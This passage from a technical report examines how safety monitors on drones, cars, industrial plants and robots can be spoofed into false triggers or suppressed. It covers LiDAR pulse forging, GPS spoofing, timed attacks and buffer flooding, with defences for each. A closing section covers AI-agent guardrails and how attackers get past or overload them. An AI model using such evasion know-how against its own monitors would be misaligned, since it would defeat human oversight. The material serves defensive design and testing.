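| Lost link | Regular radio messages from the operator | Anyone who can jam the link or overload the operator's server; mobile network staff | Fly home | Strong headwind; new obstacle on the direct route; landing pad occupied | Link steady for 10 seconds and operator confirms |
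| Doubtful position | Satellite position, compared with motion sensors | Anyone nearby who can jam or spoof satellite signals | Hover, then land after 60 seconds | Above a road, water or a crowd; gusts near a building | Automatic after 10 seconds of consistent positions |
| Low battery | Battery sensor and estimated distance home | Anyone who can forge the position or delay the flight; battery suppliers; maintenance staff | Fly home, or land if home is out of reach | No safe landing place nearby; landing pad occupied | None in flight; staff inspect and recharge |
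| Obstacle | Cameras and distance sensors | Anyone who can place, fly or project something in the route | Stop and hover | Another aircraft close behind; little charge left | Automatic once the way is clear |

Flying home and the battery estimate also depend on position, so one forged satellite signal can influence three of the four failsafes. A forged signal that agrees with the motion sensors can also end the response to a doubtful position, much as forged signals did in the field trials by Noh and colleagues.

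One response can also trigger another. If the drone has six minutes of spare charge and each false obstacle delays it by 90 seconds, an attacker can use up the reserve with four false obstacles and trigger the low-battery failsafe without access to the battery.

An analyst can check the 12 ordered pairs that four triggers give by hand, but twenty triggers give 380. With that many, it makes sense to start with pairs that share a source and pairs in which one response uses up something the other needs, such as battery charge, time or the attention of remote staff.

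### What hazard analysis contributes

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, already covers false triggers. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, and the system's control actions. Each action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't provide it when needed, provides it when doing so causes harm, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

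*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis et al., 2022) applies STPA to automatic emergency braking. It lists unexpected braking when no collision is imminent as an unsafe action and links it to the hazard of travelling at an inappropriate speed. The paper prints only some of its hazards, and the printed ones about distance concern the gap to the object the car is tracking, not the gap to the car behind. An analyst using the printed hazards could record false braking and still overlook the rear-end crash that makes it dangerous.

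They used the analysis to design monitors and tested them in two simulated scenarios. In the first, they falsified the signal that tells the speed controller when emergency braking is active. The car braked and accelerated at the same time, and its gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. A monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before the gap became unsafe, but the monitors on the network and at the speed controller did not. In the second, extra messages on the car's internal network delayed the distance data. The network monitor reported this earlier than the monitor at the braking controller.

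These results support placing monitors at several points in a system. However, both scenarios weaken braking that the car needs, and neither causes unnecessary braking, even though the researchers had identified that danger in their analysis.

STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson presented in 2013, extends STPA to deliberate causes. For example, an analyst can list a forged signal as a cause of unexpected braking. Neither method estimates how likely an attack is, and both depend on the analyst to think of the states in which an action such as braking does harm.

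### Attack-fault trees and the attacker's timing

An attack-fault tree shows how attacks and accidental faults can combine to cause an unwanted event. The event is at the top, and logical gates connect it to its causes. An OR gate requires at least one of the causes below it, an AND gate requires all of them, an ordered AND gate requires all of them in sequence, and a voting gate requires a set number of them.

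*Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher, 2022) describes how to turn attack-fault trees into runtime monitors. The method attaches an observable event, such as a message between two parts of a robot's software, to each cause in the tree and translates each branch into a rule for the monitor. The paper's example is a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear facility. If the rover measures radiation of 250 units or more, it must stop its work and go to the entrance for decontamination. The event at the top of the tree is radiation damage to the rover, which can follow if the rover stays too long or if an attacker alters its destination. In one run, the monitor reported a failure because the rover measured 257 units and received its next command to move 14.1 seconds later, past the 10-second limit.

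The tree has no branch for a forged reading of 250 or more. Such a reading would let an attacker send a healthy rover back to the entrance at will, but it would also keep the rover away from radiation, so it could not cause the tree's top event. This attack needs a separate tree for the event "the rover abandons its inspection without reason". Cardoso and colleagues recognise that other unwanted events need their own trees, and leave the response after detection to future work. They also agree with earlier researchers that runtime events alone cannot show whether an attack or a fault caused a failure.

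Trees with a harmful response as the top event would fill much of this gap, provided the analyst handles timing correctly. Suppose the top event is "the drone lands on a road although nothing is wrong", and the drone spends a tenth of its flight above roads. If accidental false alarms are equally likely at any moment, one in ten will occur above a road. But an attacker can wait until the drone is above a road and then cause the alarm, so multiplying by one tenth, as in an ordinary fault tree, understates the danger of the attack tenfold.

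### What the road-vehicle rules require

SAE International's *ISO/SAE 21434 Road Vehicles* (2021) is the main cybersecurity standard for cars. It defines processes for managing risk without prescribing specific technologies. In its central method, threat analysis and risk assessment, the analyst first identifies the parts of the vehicle worth protecting and the damage that could follow if someone altered, disabled or read them. The analyst then describes possible attacks, rates their feasibility and the severity of the damage, and decides how to treat each risk.

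This method can cover false triggers if the analyst writes down the right damage. Writing "emergency braking fails" leads the analyst to suppression attacks, and writing "the car brakes fully on a motorway with another vehicle close behind" leads to false-trigger attacks. The list of harmful states belongs under the attacker's window of opportunity, which feasibility ratings can also reflect. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues argue in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that existing versions of the method fall short for automated vehicles because they were designed for conventional ones.

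The 2021 edition will remain current for some time, since Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the second edition to begin in 2026 and take more than three years. The standards bodies have also been working on two additional scales, including cybersecurity assurance levels. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) explains that these levels help justify how broadly and deeply developers work on a requirement. Working more rigorously on a requirement doesn't help with an attack that the assessment never listed.

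UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the legal cybersecurity requirements for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers the vehicle's individual elements and their interactions with one another and with external systems. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done so. An exhaustive assessment should include false braking, but the paragraph that requires the assessment does not name it.

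The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A forged radio message clearly falls under this definition. A mirror or a printed picture is harder to classify, because the sensor works normally. Manufacturers could reasonably disagree about whether such an attack belongs in the cybersecurity assessment, the ordinary safety assessment or both, and it may end up in neither.

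The authority or its testing service tests a sample of the manufacturer's security measures, focusing on risks that the assessment rated high. If the manufacturer regards needless braking as a harmless error and rates it low, these tests may never cover it.

UN R155 continues to change. The countries that apply it adopted better explanations and examples of spoofing threats (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2023). In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed further changes to the lists of threats and countermeasures, including entries on spoofed messages and denial of service (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2026).

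### What the industrial standards require

IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in the process industries, comes closer to an explicit requirement on false triggers. In February 2026, the International Electrotechnical Commission still listed the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) cites a clause that requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips for each safety function. Another clause requires a security risk assessment, which, according to Cusimano and Gale, must describe the threats, the possible consequences and their likelihood, and any further risk reduction needed. A third clause requires a design that can withstand the identified risks.

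None of these clauses explicitly requires the analyst to work out how an attacker could cause a false trip and when that trip would do the most harm.

Terminology makes the omission more likely. IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, calls a failure that needlessly triggers a safety function a "safe failure". Ye says engineers often ignore the limit on false trips for this reason, but warns that false trips make a plant less safe, because operators may start to bypass the safety function and every restart creates opportunities for human error.

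Ye derives a formula for the false-trip rate of a system that trips when at least M of its N sensors report danger. For M of 2 or more, the rate is

M × C(N, M) × ((1 − β)λ)ᴹ × Tᴹ⁻¹ + βλ

λ is the false-alarm rate of one sensor, T is the average time to repair it, and C(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M sensors from N. β is the share of failures that affect all the sensors together, for example because of a shared power supply. If M is 1, the rate is Nλ.

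An attack-surface analysis can add two columns to such a calculation: the number of sensors an attacker must forge to cause a trip, which is M, and the number an attacker must corrupt to prevent one, which is N − M + 1. The table assumes that each sensor gives one false alarm in ten years, that a repair takes 72 hours and that β is 5 per cent.

| Sensors needed for a trip | Accidental false trips | Sensors to forge for a false trip | Sensors to corrupt to prevent a trip |
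|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | One in 10 years | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 2 | One in 5 years | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | One in 194 years | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | One in 184 years | 2 | 2 |

The systems in the last two rows have nearly the same rate of accidental false trips, but the last one is harder to suppress. In that system, about 92 per cent of false trips come from shared causes. An attacker who can reach all three sensors through one network or maintenance laptop is another shared cause, which β doesn't include because it describes equipment failures. The analyst should therefore count the separate routes to the sensors rather than the sensors.

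Marszal expects attacks on the safety system alone to achieve very little, because a catastrophe also requires a dangerous condition in the process. His method is to check, for each scenario in the plant's existing hazard study, whether an attacker could cause the initial failure and defeat every safeguard. A spring-loaded relief valve, for instance, stops a remote attack because nobody can disable it over a network.

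The method makes good use of work the plant has already done, and it suits an attack like the one Triton was probably meant for. However, it treats the safety system only as a safeguard. In a false-trigger attack, the trip itself is the initial failure, and the relevant safeguards are those that protect the plant during the shutdown and restart. The same method could cover this attack if the hazard study included "the safety system trips without cause" as a starting event. Cusimano and Gale already recommend including costly events such as lost production, but listing a false trip only as a financial loss may hide the danger to workers during the restart.

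The next edition of IEC 61508 is unlikely to settle what the analysis must cover. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives its expected date as early 2027. The draft from BSI, the British standards body, contains binding requirements on malicious action only for the hazard and risk analysis phase and refers readers to other standards for the rest.

### When a monitor is still worth having

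Once the analyst knows how someone could trigger a response and what harm it would do, a simple calculation can show whether the monitor still does more good than harm. For each hour of operation, it does if

h·d·H > f·R + a·s·R*

The left side is the harm the monitor prevents, where h is the rate of real hazards, d is the share it detects, and H is the harm of an unhandled hazard. On the right, f is the rate of accidental false alarms and R is the average harm each one causes. The last term covers attacks, where a is the rate of attempts, s is the share that succeed, and R* is the harm each success causes at the moment the attacker picks.

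Suppose a drone meets a real hazard once in 10,000 hours and has an accidental false alarm equally often, so h and f are both 0.0001 per hour. The monitor detects 90 per cent of hazards, and half of all attacks succeed. We set H to 1 and measure the other harms relative to it. The drone responds to an alarm by landing, which causes a harm of 0.5 on a road and almost none elsewhere. A tenth of the flight is above roads, so an accidental false alarm causes an average harm of 0.05.

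Without attacks, the monitor prevents 0.00009 units of harm per hour and causes 0.000005, a net benefit of 0.000085. The attack rate that cancels this benefit is

a = 0.000085 / (0.5 × R*)

If the attacker strikes at random moments, R* is 0.05 and the break-even rate is 0.0034 attempts per flight hour. If the attacker waits until the drone is above a road, R* is 0.5 and the break-even rate drops to 0.00034. For a company that flies 30,000 hours a year, that is about 100 attempts a year in the first case and about ten in the second.

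All these numbers are illustrative, and most of the inputs are hard to obtain. Engineers can often estimate f from experience and d from tests with known hazards. They rarely know R*, because few of them list the states in which a response is harmful. Any estimate of s applies only to the attacks and software version they tested. The attack rate is the least certain input. Cusimano and Gale point out that there is no database of cyber event frequencies, so assessors mostly rank threats against one another. The rate can also jump when somebody publishes a working attack method.

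It is therefore more useful to calculate the break-even rate and then judge whether attacks could plausibly become that frequent. The calculation leaves out suppression attacks, which reduce d, and attacks that create real hazards, which increase h. It also assumes that the response prevents all harm from every detected hazard. Finally, it combines harm to different people, so a monitor that protects a company's drones by occasionally landing one on a road may pass the test and still be unacceptable to drivers.

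The same formula can compare two settings of one monitor. Suppose a less sensitive setting detects 80 per cent of hazards instead of 90 but lets only 10 per cent of attacks succeed instead of 50, while everything else stays the same. Its benefit without attacks is 0.000075, slightly less than before. If the attacker waits for a road, the two settings do equally well when

0.000085 − 0.25a = 0.000075 − 0.05a

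which gives a rate of 0.00005 attempts per hour, or one in 20,000 hours. With more attacks than that, the less sensitive setting is better. This is well below the rate at which the original monitor does more harm than good, so a company may have reason to change the setting long before it has reason to switch the monitor off.

### Testing by causing the response

Acceptance tests usually create a real hazard and check that the response runs. Adversarial tests should also start from a harmless situation and try to trigger the response. In both cases, the testers use only the kinds of influence that the attacker has in the analysis.

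To test the drone's position monitor, the testers would feed increasingly false positions into a simulated receiver and record the smallest error and the shortest duration that make the drone hover. They would then test suppression by feeding in dangerously false positions and looking for the errors that escape detection longest. If they tested only suppression, developers could get better results by making the monitor oversensitive.

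PlanFuzz, which Wan and colleagues built to find needless stops by driverless cars, shows that software can do much of the search for false triggers. Fixed tests, such as the steel plate and parked cars in the US braking standard, are easier to repeat, but developers can tune a system to pass them without making it resistant to other false triggers.

Testers can also set off the response directly in each harmful state, for example by switching on the violation signal in a simulator, so they don't need a working attack. This measures R*, and the result stays useful if someone later finds a new way to trigger the monitor. For the delivery drone, testers would force a landing above a road, over water and in strong wind, then record where the drone comes down and what it could hit.

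The system's return to normal operation after a safety response needs separate tests. Testers hold the false trigger for different lengths of time, release it and repeat it, while recording the remaining charge, the time lost and what the operators do. They also delay, falsify or remove the services that recovery depends on, one at a time. A test in which a whole fleet requests help at once can show whether the remote staff become the bottleneck.

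Most of this work belongs in simulators, shielded enclosures and closed test areas. Jamming or spoofing radio signals outdoors without permission is illegal in many countries, and testers can often feed false values into the system after the receiver instead. They still need some tests on the real machine, because a simulator may incorrectly predict how quickly the machine brakes or how far the wind carries it.

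If an attack fails in all of 300 independent attempts, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time under the same conditions. But an attacker who uses a different method or waits for different weather may still succeed every time. A software update can also change the result, so testers should repeat the relevant tests whenever a sensor, threshold or response changes.

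## How can a monitor be made harder to deceive, overload or tamper with?

If testers find that they can trigger a response too easily, the quickest remedy is to move the monitor's threshold, but that makes the response easier to suppress. Suppose a car brakes when the measured gap to the vehicle ahead falls below 40 metres. An attacker needs a measurement error of 10 metres to make the car brake needlessly at a safe gap of 50 metres, and an error of 20 metres to keep it from braking at a dangerous gap of 20 metres. If the threshold is lowered to 30 metres, causing the needless braking takes an error of 20 metres, but preventing the necessary braking takes only 10.

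Suppose a monitor triggers when the measured gap falls below a threshold T. An attacker needs to introduce an error of s − T to cause a false trigger at a safe gap s, and an error of T − g to suppress the response at a dangerous gap g. These errors add up to s − g regardless of T, so changing the threshold makes one attack harder and the other easier by the same amount. To make both harder, designers have to reduce the error that an attacker can introduce.

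### Voting between channels

Many monitors act only if at least M of N channels report danger, where a channel is a sensor and its connection to the monitor. As with industrial trips, an attacker must then compromise M channels to cause a false trigger and N − M + 1 to suppress a real one. These numbers always add up to N + 1, so for a fixed number of channels, raising M makes false triggers harder to cause but real ones easier to suppress, which is the same trade-off as with the threshold. The last column of the table shows how many signals an attacker must forge for each attack if one signal can fool two of the channels.

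| Channels that must agree | Channels for a false trigger | Channels for suppression | Sum | Forged signals if two channels share a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Adding channels can make both attacks harder, unlike moving a threshold. To withstand q compromised channels in either direction, both M and N − M + 1 must be at least q + 1, so N must be at least 2q + 1. Al-Eryani's proof gives the same number for a single measured quantity.

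The count is correct only if the attacker has to compromise each channel separately. Three satellite receivers on one drone all accept the same forged signal, so they count as one channel. Two identical cameras that see the same projected pedestrian also count as one. A car with a camera, radar and LiDAR is better protected, because a picture that fools the camera returns no matching radar echo. But *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that combining sensors this way works only while most of them function correctly.

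Darkness can weaken a monitor that relies on agreement between sensors. Suppose a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors (camera, radar and LiDAR) report an obstacle. During the day, an attacker would have to blind two of them to prevent braking. At night the camera may miss a dark object, and then blinding either the radar or the LiDAR is enough.

Sensors that share a supplier can also be compromised together. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, earlier research on LiDAR attacks assumed that the attacker was outside the sensor and had to keep interfering with its light. Malware inside the sensor makes this interference unnecessary. If the same malicious update reached three LiDARs of one model, they would not be independent checks on one another, even if they faced in different directions.

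### Authenticating the inputs

Authentication lets a monitor reject inputs that do not come from a genuine source. Devices can cryptographically sign the messages they exchange, but a LiDAR echo is light reflected off an ordinary surface, which has no way to add a signature. Designers therefore have to mark the light before it leaves the sensor.

Some commercial LiDARs send pulses in pairs and randomly vary the interval within each pair. The receiver accepts only pairs with the expected interval. An attacker who floods the receiver with pulses can defeat this check by chance. Ten false pulses form 45 pairs, so if each pair has a 2 per cent chance of matching the interval, on average 0.9 pairs will match.

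Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, add a second random mark, the ratio between the strengths of the two pulses. The receiver accepts a pair only if

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

where Δt and r are the interval and strength ratio that the LiDAR sent, Δt′ and r′ are the measured values, and τ and ε are the tolerances. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio survives the journey. If only one in ten of the matching false pairs also had the right ratio, the average in the example above would fall from 0.9 to 0.09.

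In the experiment, false pulses erased from the LiDAR's data a pedestrian who was 40 metres away. Every measurement under attack failed without the new check, but 73 per cent succeeded with it, and the pedestrian reappeared. Nonaka and colleagues scanned an indoor scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength check to the recorded data afterwards, so they did not run the complete check in real time. They also tested only this kind of flooding, and they note that an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require other defences. The mirrors that Yahia and colleagues used, for example, return genuine pulses with the correct interval and ratio.

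Existing LiDAR defences of this kind protect better against false triggers than against suppression, because an attacker's pulses must pass the defence's check to create an obstacle but only have to drown out the real echo to hide one. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes random pulse timing as an effective defence against injected points. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports that random timing and pulse marking make it hard to insert a chosen shape, but it also describes an attack that removes objects without synchronising with the sensor. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier work in which none of the built-in protections reliably prevented missed pedestrians.

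Message authentication has a similar limit, because a jammed message never arrives to be checked. Both ends must also support the same method, which is a serious obstacle for TCAS, since it has to work with transponders going back decades, but a small one for a company that makes both the drone and its controller. A signature also shows only who sent a message, so a compromised device with a valid key can sign a false reading.

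### Checking whether the input is physically possible

A plausibility check compares a reading with what physics allows, as the motion models that protect drones do. For LiDAR, the defences that Nonaka and colleagues review include checks on shadows, on which objects hide others, and on consistency over time. A solid car blocks the laser, so if the sensor detects a wall through an apparent car, the points that form the car are suspect.

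These checks need no cooperation from other devices and often no new hardware, so engineers can add them to existing machines. They can flag false points but cannot recover a real echo that the attacker has drowned out, so they help most against false triggers, where discarding the suspect points is enough.

Attackers can also stay within the limits. Suppose the car from the first example takes ten readings a second and rejects any reading that differs by more than 0.2 metres from the gap it expects. An attacker can no longer shift the measured gap from 50 to 40 metres at once, but can still shift it by 2 metres per second and trigger the brakes after five seconds. A limit of 0.05 metres would extend this to 20 seconds, long enough for many attackers to lose their position beside the car. But ordinary sensor noise would exceed the tighter limit more often.

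Checks can also make a vehicle miss real hazards. One that rejects forged obstacles because they appear suddenly would also reject a child who runs out from behind a parked van. The limits are also hard to choose in advance. *D-SLAMSpoof* tests a countermeasure that suppresses sudden errors in a vehicle's estimated position, but reports that its settings are hard to choose when the route is unknown. Some designers instead limit what the sensor accepts, but according to *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, this also reduces the LiDAR's range and sensitivity to real objects.

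### Waiting for confirmation

A monitor can also wait before responding until a danger has persisted for some time. The three-frame rule removed almost two-thirds of the false braking in the simulated LiDAR attacks. However, it can delay the response by up to 0.3 seconds, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 9 metres in that time.

A 0.3-second wait before braking can decide whether a car stops in time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 56.25 metres to stop. If an obstacle first becomes visible at 60 metres, a car that brakes at once stops 3.75 metres short of it. A car that waits 0.3 seconds has only 51 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at 9.2 metres per second (33 kilometres per hour). The same wait adds very little distance in slow traffic, so the required time could depend on speed.

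A monitor can wait for several frames to show an obstacle before it responds, which works like a vote among sensors. If three consecutive frames must show the obstacle, a false trigger requires three forged frames in a row, but an attacker can suppress the response by corrupting every third frame. If two of the last three frames are enough, both triggering a false response and suppressing a real one require corrupting two frames out of three. This protection is weaker than using separate sensors, because an attacker who can forge one frame can often forge the next.

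How long a monitor can safely wait before reporting lost contact depends on the machine. RV-Fabric, a system for monitoring large networks of internet-connected devices, reports a device after 5 seconds of silence and a gateway, which relays data from many devices, after 10. *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues, 2026) presents the system for settings such as water plants, where such a delay is usually acceptable. A car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 150 metres in 5 seconds.

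### Putting the monitor on separate hardware

All these measures fail if an attacker can change the monitor's program or stop it from running. Designers can prevent this by isolating the monitor from the software it watches. In *S3A*, a Simplex system controls an inverted pendulum, and its decision module and fallback controller run on a separate chip. The pendulum's sensors and motor connect to this chip through a microcontroller. The main computer can read sensor values from the chip's memory and leave a command there, but the command reaches the motor only if the decision module accepts it. An attacker with full administrator rights on the main computer therefore cannot bypass the check.

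The chip also times the main controller, a simple program that should take between 4.6 and 5.7 microseconds per cycle. The computer sends the chip a short message at the start and end of each cycle, and if a message comes too early or too late, the chip switches to the fallback controller. The chip times the computer's idle periods too, so that malicious code cannot run unnoticed between cycles.

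To imitate malicious code, the experimenters added loops of arithmetic to the controller. Even the shortest loop made the controller exceed its permitted time, so the chip could detect the change within 5.7 microseconds. For comparison, they took over the controller and sent the voltage that would topple the pendulum fastest. A Simplex monitor that checked only the pendulum's position and angle took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to detect the attack. (The paper's table gives 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 per second take 100.) Each timing message used only 0.05 microseconds of the main processor's time.

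These results come from an unusually predictable program. The experimenters switched off interrupts while the controller ran and reserved a processor core for it. The paper also acknowledges that Simplex protects only against dangers its designers have specified. For example, the Stuxnet malware damaged motors by alternating between very high and very low speeds, and a decision module that did not check for this would have let the commands through.

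The timing check also gives an attacker a new way to trigger the fallback controller. In the experiments, traffic on the computer's shared data connection occasionally delayed the main controller by much more than the permitted margin. *S3A* argues that a proper real-time system would prevent or limit such delays. Without that protection, an attacker who can run an ordinary program on the same computer might trigger the fallback just by keeping the connection busy.

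According to *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023), some commercial computers for vehicles, including Nvidia's DRIVE AGX Orin, already contain a separate microcontroller built to the strictest automotive safety level. Manufacturers include it mainly to handle accidental faults, so whether it resists an attacker depends on who can change its software and which inputs it must accept from the main computer.

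### Isolating the monitor on a shared computer

Many robots have no room or budget for another chip. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (Abela, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) describes how to protect the monitor in RV-TEE, a design that combines runtime monitoring with a trusted execution environment, a protected area where code can run out of reach of the operating system. RV-TEE keeps the most sensitive functions and data there, such as cryptographic keys. The monitor runs outside the protected area, partly because resources inside it are limited, so the monitor needs its own protection.

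One kind of attacker can run malicious programs on the computer but has no administrator rights. Running the monitor in a container, which the operating system separates from other programs and their files, is meant to protect it from this attacker. In tests with a chat application, monitoring added no measurable time without containers and 0.02 per cent with them. But the tests included artificial pauses to imitate people typing, so the programs spent much of the time waiting. The overhead could be much higher for a robot that checks hundreds of messages a second. The tests also did not include an attempt to break into the container.

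The other attacker has complete control of the operating system, and a container cannot stop them, so Abela and colleagues aim only to make tampering visible afterwards. A separate security device calculates a code for each log entry using a fresh piece of a secret key, then destroys that piece. Investigators keep a copy of the key elsewhere and can recalculate every code. An attacker who takes over later can't alter an earlier entry without detection, because the piece of key that protected it is gone. New entries can still be false, and the log does not prevent harmful actions, but it would give investigators reliable evidence of how the attack began. When the paper appeared, a first prototype could monitor a robot system, but most of the prototype's protection was still being built.

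*You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (Hasan and Mohan, 2023) proposes moving the checks into a trusted execution environment. It uses TrustZone, a feature of many ARM processors that divides the computer into a normal and a protected part. Before a command reaches a motor, the processor switches to the protected part, checks the command and switches back. In a demonstration without these checks, malicious code in a small rover switched off a motor and left the rover stranded halfway along its route.

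The switch took about 66 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi running Linux, which is too slow for a robot that sends commands every 20 milliseconds. It took 2 milliseconds in a simulation of a simpler processor without Linux.

*Guardauto* (2020), a protection system for self-driving software, rejects TrustZone because TrustZone offers only one protected area and so cannot separate several components from one another. *Guardauto* instead uses virtual machines for stronger separation and containers for better performance. Any design in which protected and ordinary programs share a processor can still be attacked through the circuits they share. Abela and colleagues point out that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on every major type of trusted execution environment built into processors, mainly for this reason. A separate chip avoids most of this problem but communicates more slowly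 with the main computer.

### Isolation does not make the inputs true

Isolation protects the monitor's code but not its inputs. The rover, for example, follows a painted line, and the protected check allows only the command that suits its position. If the rover is to the left of the line, it must turn right. If an attacker makes the line sensor report "left" when the rover is on the right, the check will block the correct command and allow the one that takes the rover further from the line, even though TrustZone guarantees that nobody has altered the rule.

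Engineers can extend the protected area to the cable between sensor and monitor. *Ringmaster* (2026) describes a drone that uses TrustZone to protect its route planner and the connections to its LiDAR and autopilot. In a test, a compromised operating system could not stop the planner from avoiding an obstacle. This design prevents malware from altering the LiDAR data on the way to the planner, but a mirror or a forged pulse changes the data before they reach the cable.

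In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent and its guardrail in a trusted execution environment at a cloud provider. The environment produces a signed statement of which code ran, so users can verify that the agent's developer did not skip or change the guardrail. When they altered a line of the guardrail's code, verification failed in all ten attempts.

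The protected system took 25 to 38 per cent longer to run the guardrail and generate answers, and each signed statement added about 0.1 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, though still under 20 US cents. The delays and the price seem acceptable for a chatbot. But the guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content in the test, and running it in a protected area did not make it more accurate. The method also requires the guardrail's code to be public. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer can use the code to find ways past the guardrail, and the attacks by Zhang and colleagues suggest that it would also help an outsider cause false violations.

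### Is monitor security still little studied?

Abela and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, in runtime verification research, securing the monitor seemed "not to be so well studied", and noted that a 2019 survey of the field's challenges had left it out. But in computer security, *S3A* and several earlier projects had already used separate hardware to protect monitoring code.

The remark is now out of date for the monitor's code. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes measurement code that stays intact even after the program it measures has become malicious. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes a monitor with formally verified checks that treats any attempt to write to its own memory as a violation. On unreliable inputs, *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) calls the work on monitors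 with disrupted communication channels small but growing. It mentions drones, where lost telemetry causes false readings and engineers have to tune the monitors by hand.

A monitor is still vulnerable if a component it trusts becomes malicious. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which verifies the actions of AI agents, assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway that approves those actions. RV-Fabric makes the same assumption about its gateways. According to Kekatos and colleagues, it can detect a gateway that goes silent but not one that sends false data.

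False triggers have received even less attention. The threat model for RV-Fabric covers attackers who corrupt, blind or exhaust the monitor, but only to hide a real attack. RV-Fabric reports any device that stops transmitting, so that jamming cannot hide an attack on that device. However, this rule also lets an attacker cause a report by jamming a healthy device, and RV-Fabric cannot determine whether a fault or an attack caused the silence. This matters much more if the report automatically shuts down a pump than if it only alerts an operator.

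### Limiting time and separating queues

A monitor that shares resources can fail even if its code and inputs are sound. The usual defence is to limit how much time or computation each check may use. When the processor is busy, a time limit still guarantees an answer by the deadline but leaves the monitor less work done, while a computation limit allows the same amount of work but lets it take longer. A monitor with strict deadlines therefore also needs processor time that no other program can take. *TrustMee* (2026), a system that verifies evidence about remote computers, gives each of its checking components a fixed computation budget and its own set of files, so that a faulty or malicious component cannot use up all the resources.

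The rover tested by Hasan and Mohan shows what a budget can mean in practice. Its controller sends four commands every 200 milliseconds, but checking all four would take it to 261 milliseconds. The system therefore checks two of the four in each cycle and chooses them at random, since an attacker could easily avoid a fixed selection. If every command is equally likely to be chosen, one altered command per cycle has a 50 per cent chance of being caught each time. The chance that at least one is caught within five cycles, or one second, is

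1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 per cent

On average, one altered command reaches the motors before a check detects the tampering. A slow rover can usually tolerate that, but a single wrong dose from a medical pump might cause harm. Designers can make important commands more likely to be checked, which leaves fewer checks for the others.

*HPCCFA* (2026) avoids part of this trade-off. Its monitor checks a program's recorded steps in batches, slightly late, but prevents unchecked output from escaping by blocking the program from exchanging data with the rest of the system until it passes. This delays every output, which would be a problem for a motor command that must arrive within milliseconds.

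Separate queues prevent one slow or malicious user from delaying the rest. In one test of RV-Fabric, two monitors read the same 2,000 messages, and one of them needed 20 milliseconds per message. With separate queues, the fast monitor finished in 0.043 seconds. With a single shared queue, it would have waited 40 seconds for the slow one. When the tests were repeated on another computer, the speedup was about 208-fold instead of 940-fold.

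Giving each agent its own guardrail can be expensive, because each guardrail needs a large model that is idle most of the time. A cheaper option is a shared guardrail that checks agents in turn, with a time limit on each check. If four agents share it and each check may take at most 10 seconds, no agent waits more than 30 seconds for its turn. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, agents queued behind one malicious document waited about two minutes. However, the limit would also cut off legitimate checks that need more time.

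Buffers help a monitor handle short bursts of messages. If R messages arrive per second and the monitor processes none, a buffer that holds C messages fills in C/R seconds. In the RV-Fabric tests, 1,000 simulated devices produced about 1,930 messages a second. At that rate, a buffer for a million messages would fill in 8.6 minutes, or in 4.3 minutes if an attacker doubled the rate.

A buffer's overflow setting can determine whether anyone notices an attack that fills it. Kekatos and colleagues sent 2,000 messages to a buffer with room for 1,000. By default, the buffer deleted the oldest 1,000 without an error message. With another setting, it refused the newest 1,000 and reported each refusal.

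RV-Fabric changes the monitor's report from "no violation" to "unknown" if messages are missing or out of order. To test this, the experimenters simulated seven security incidents together with crashes, reordered messages, silent devices and overload. They then removed one protection at a time.

| Version tested | Incidents detected | Missed and reported as "no violation" | Missed but reported as "unknown" |
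|---|---|---|---|
| Shared log file without RV-Fabric | 1 of 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Complete RV-Fabric | 7 of 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Without reliable delivery | 6 of 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Without trusted message order | 6 of 7 | 0 | 1 |
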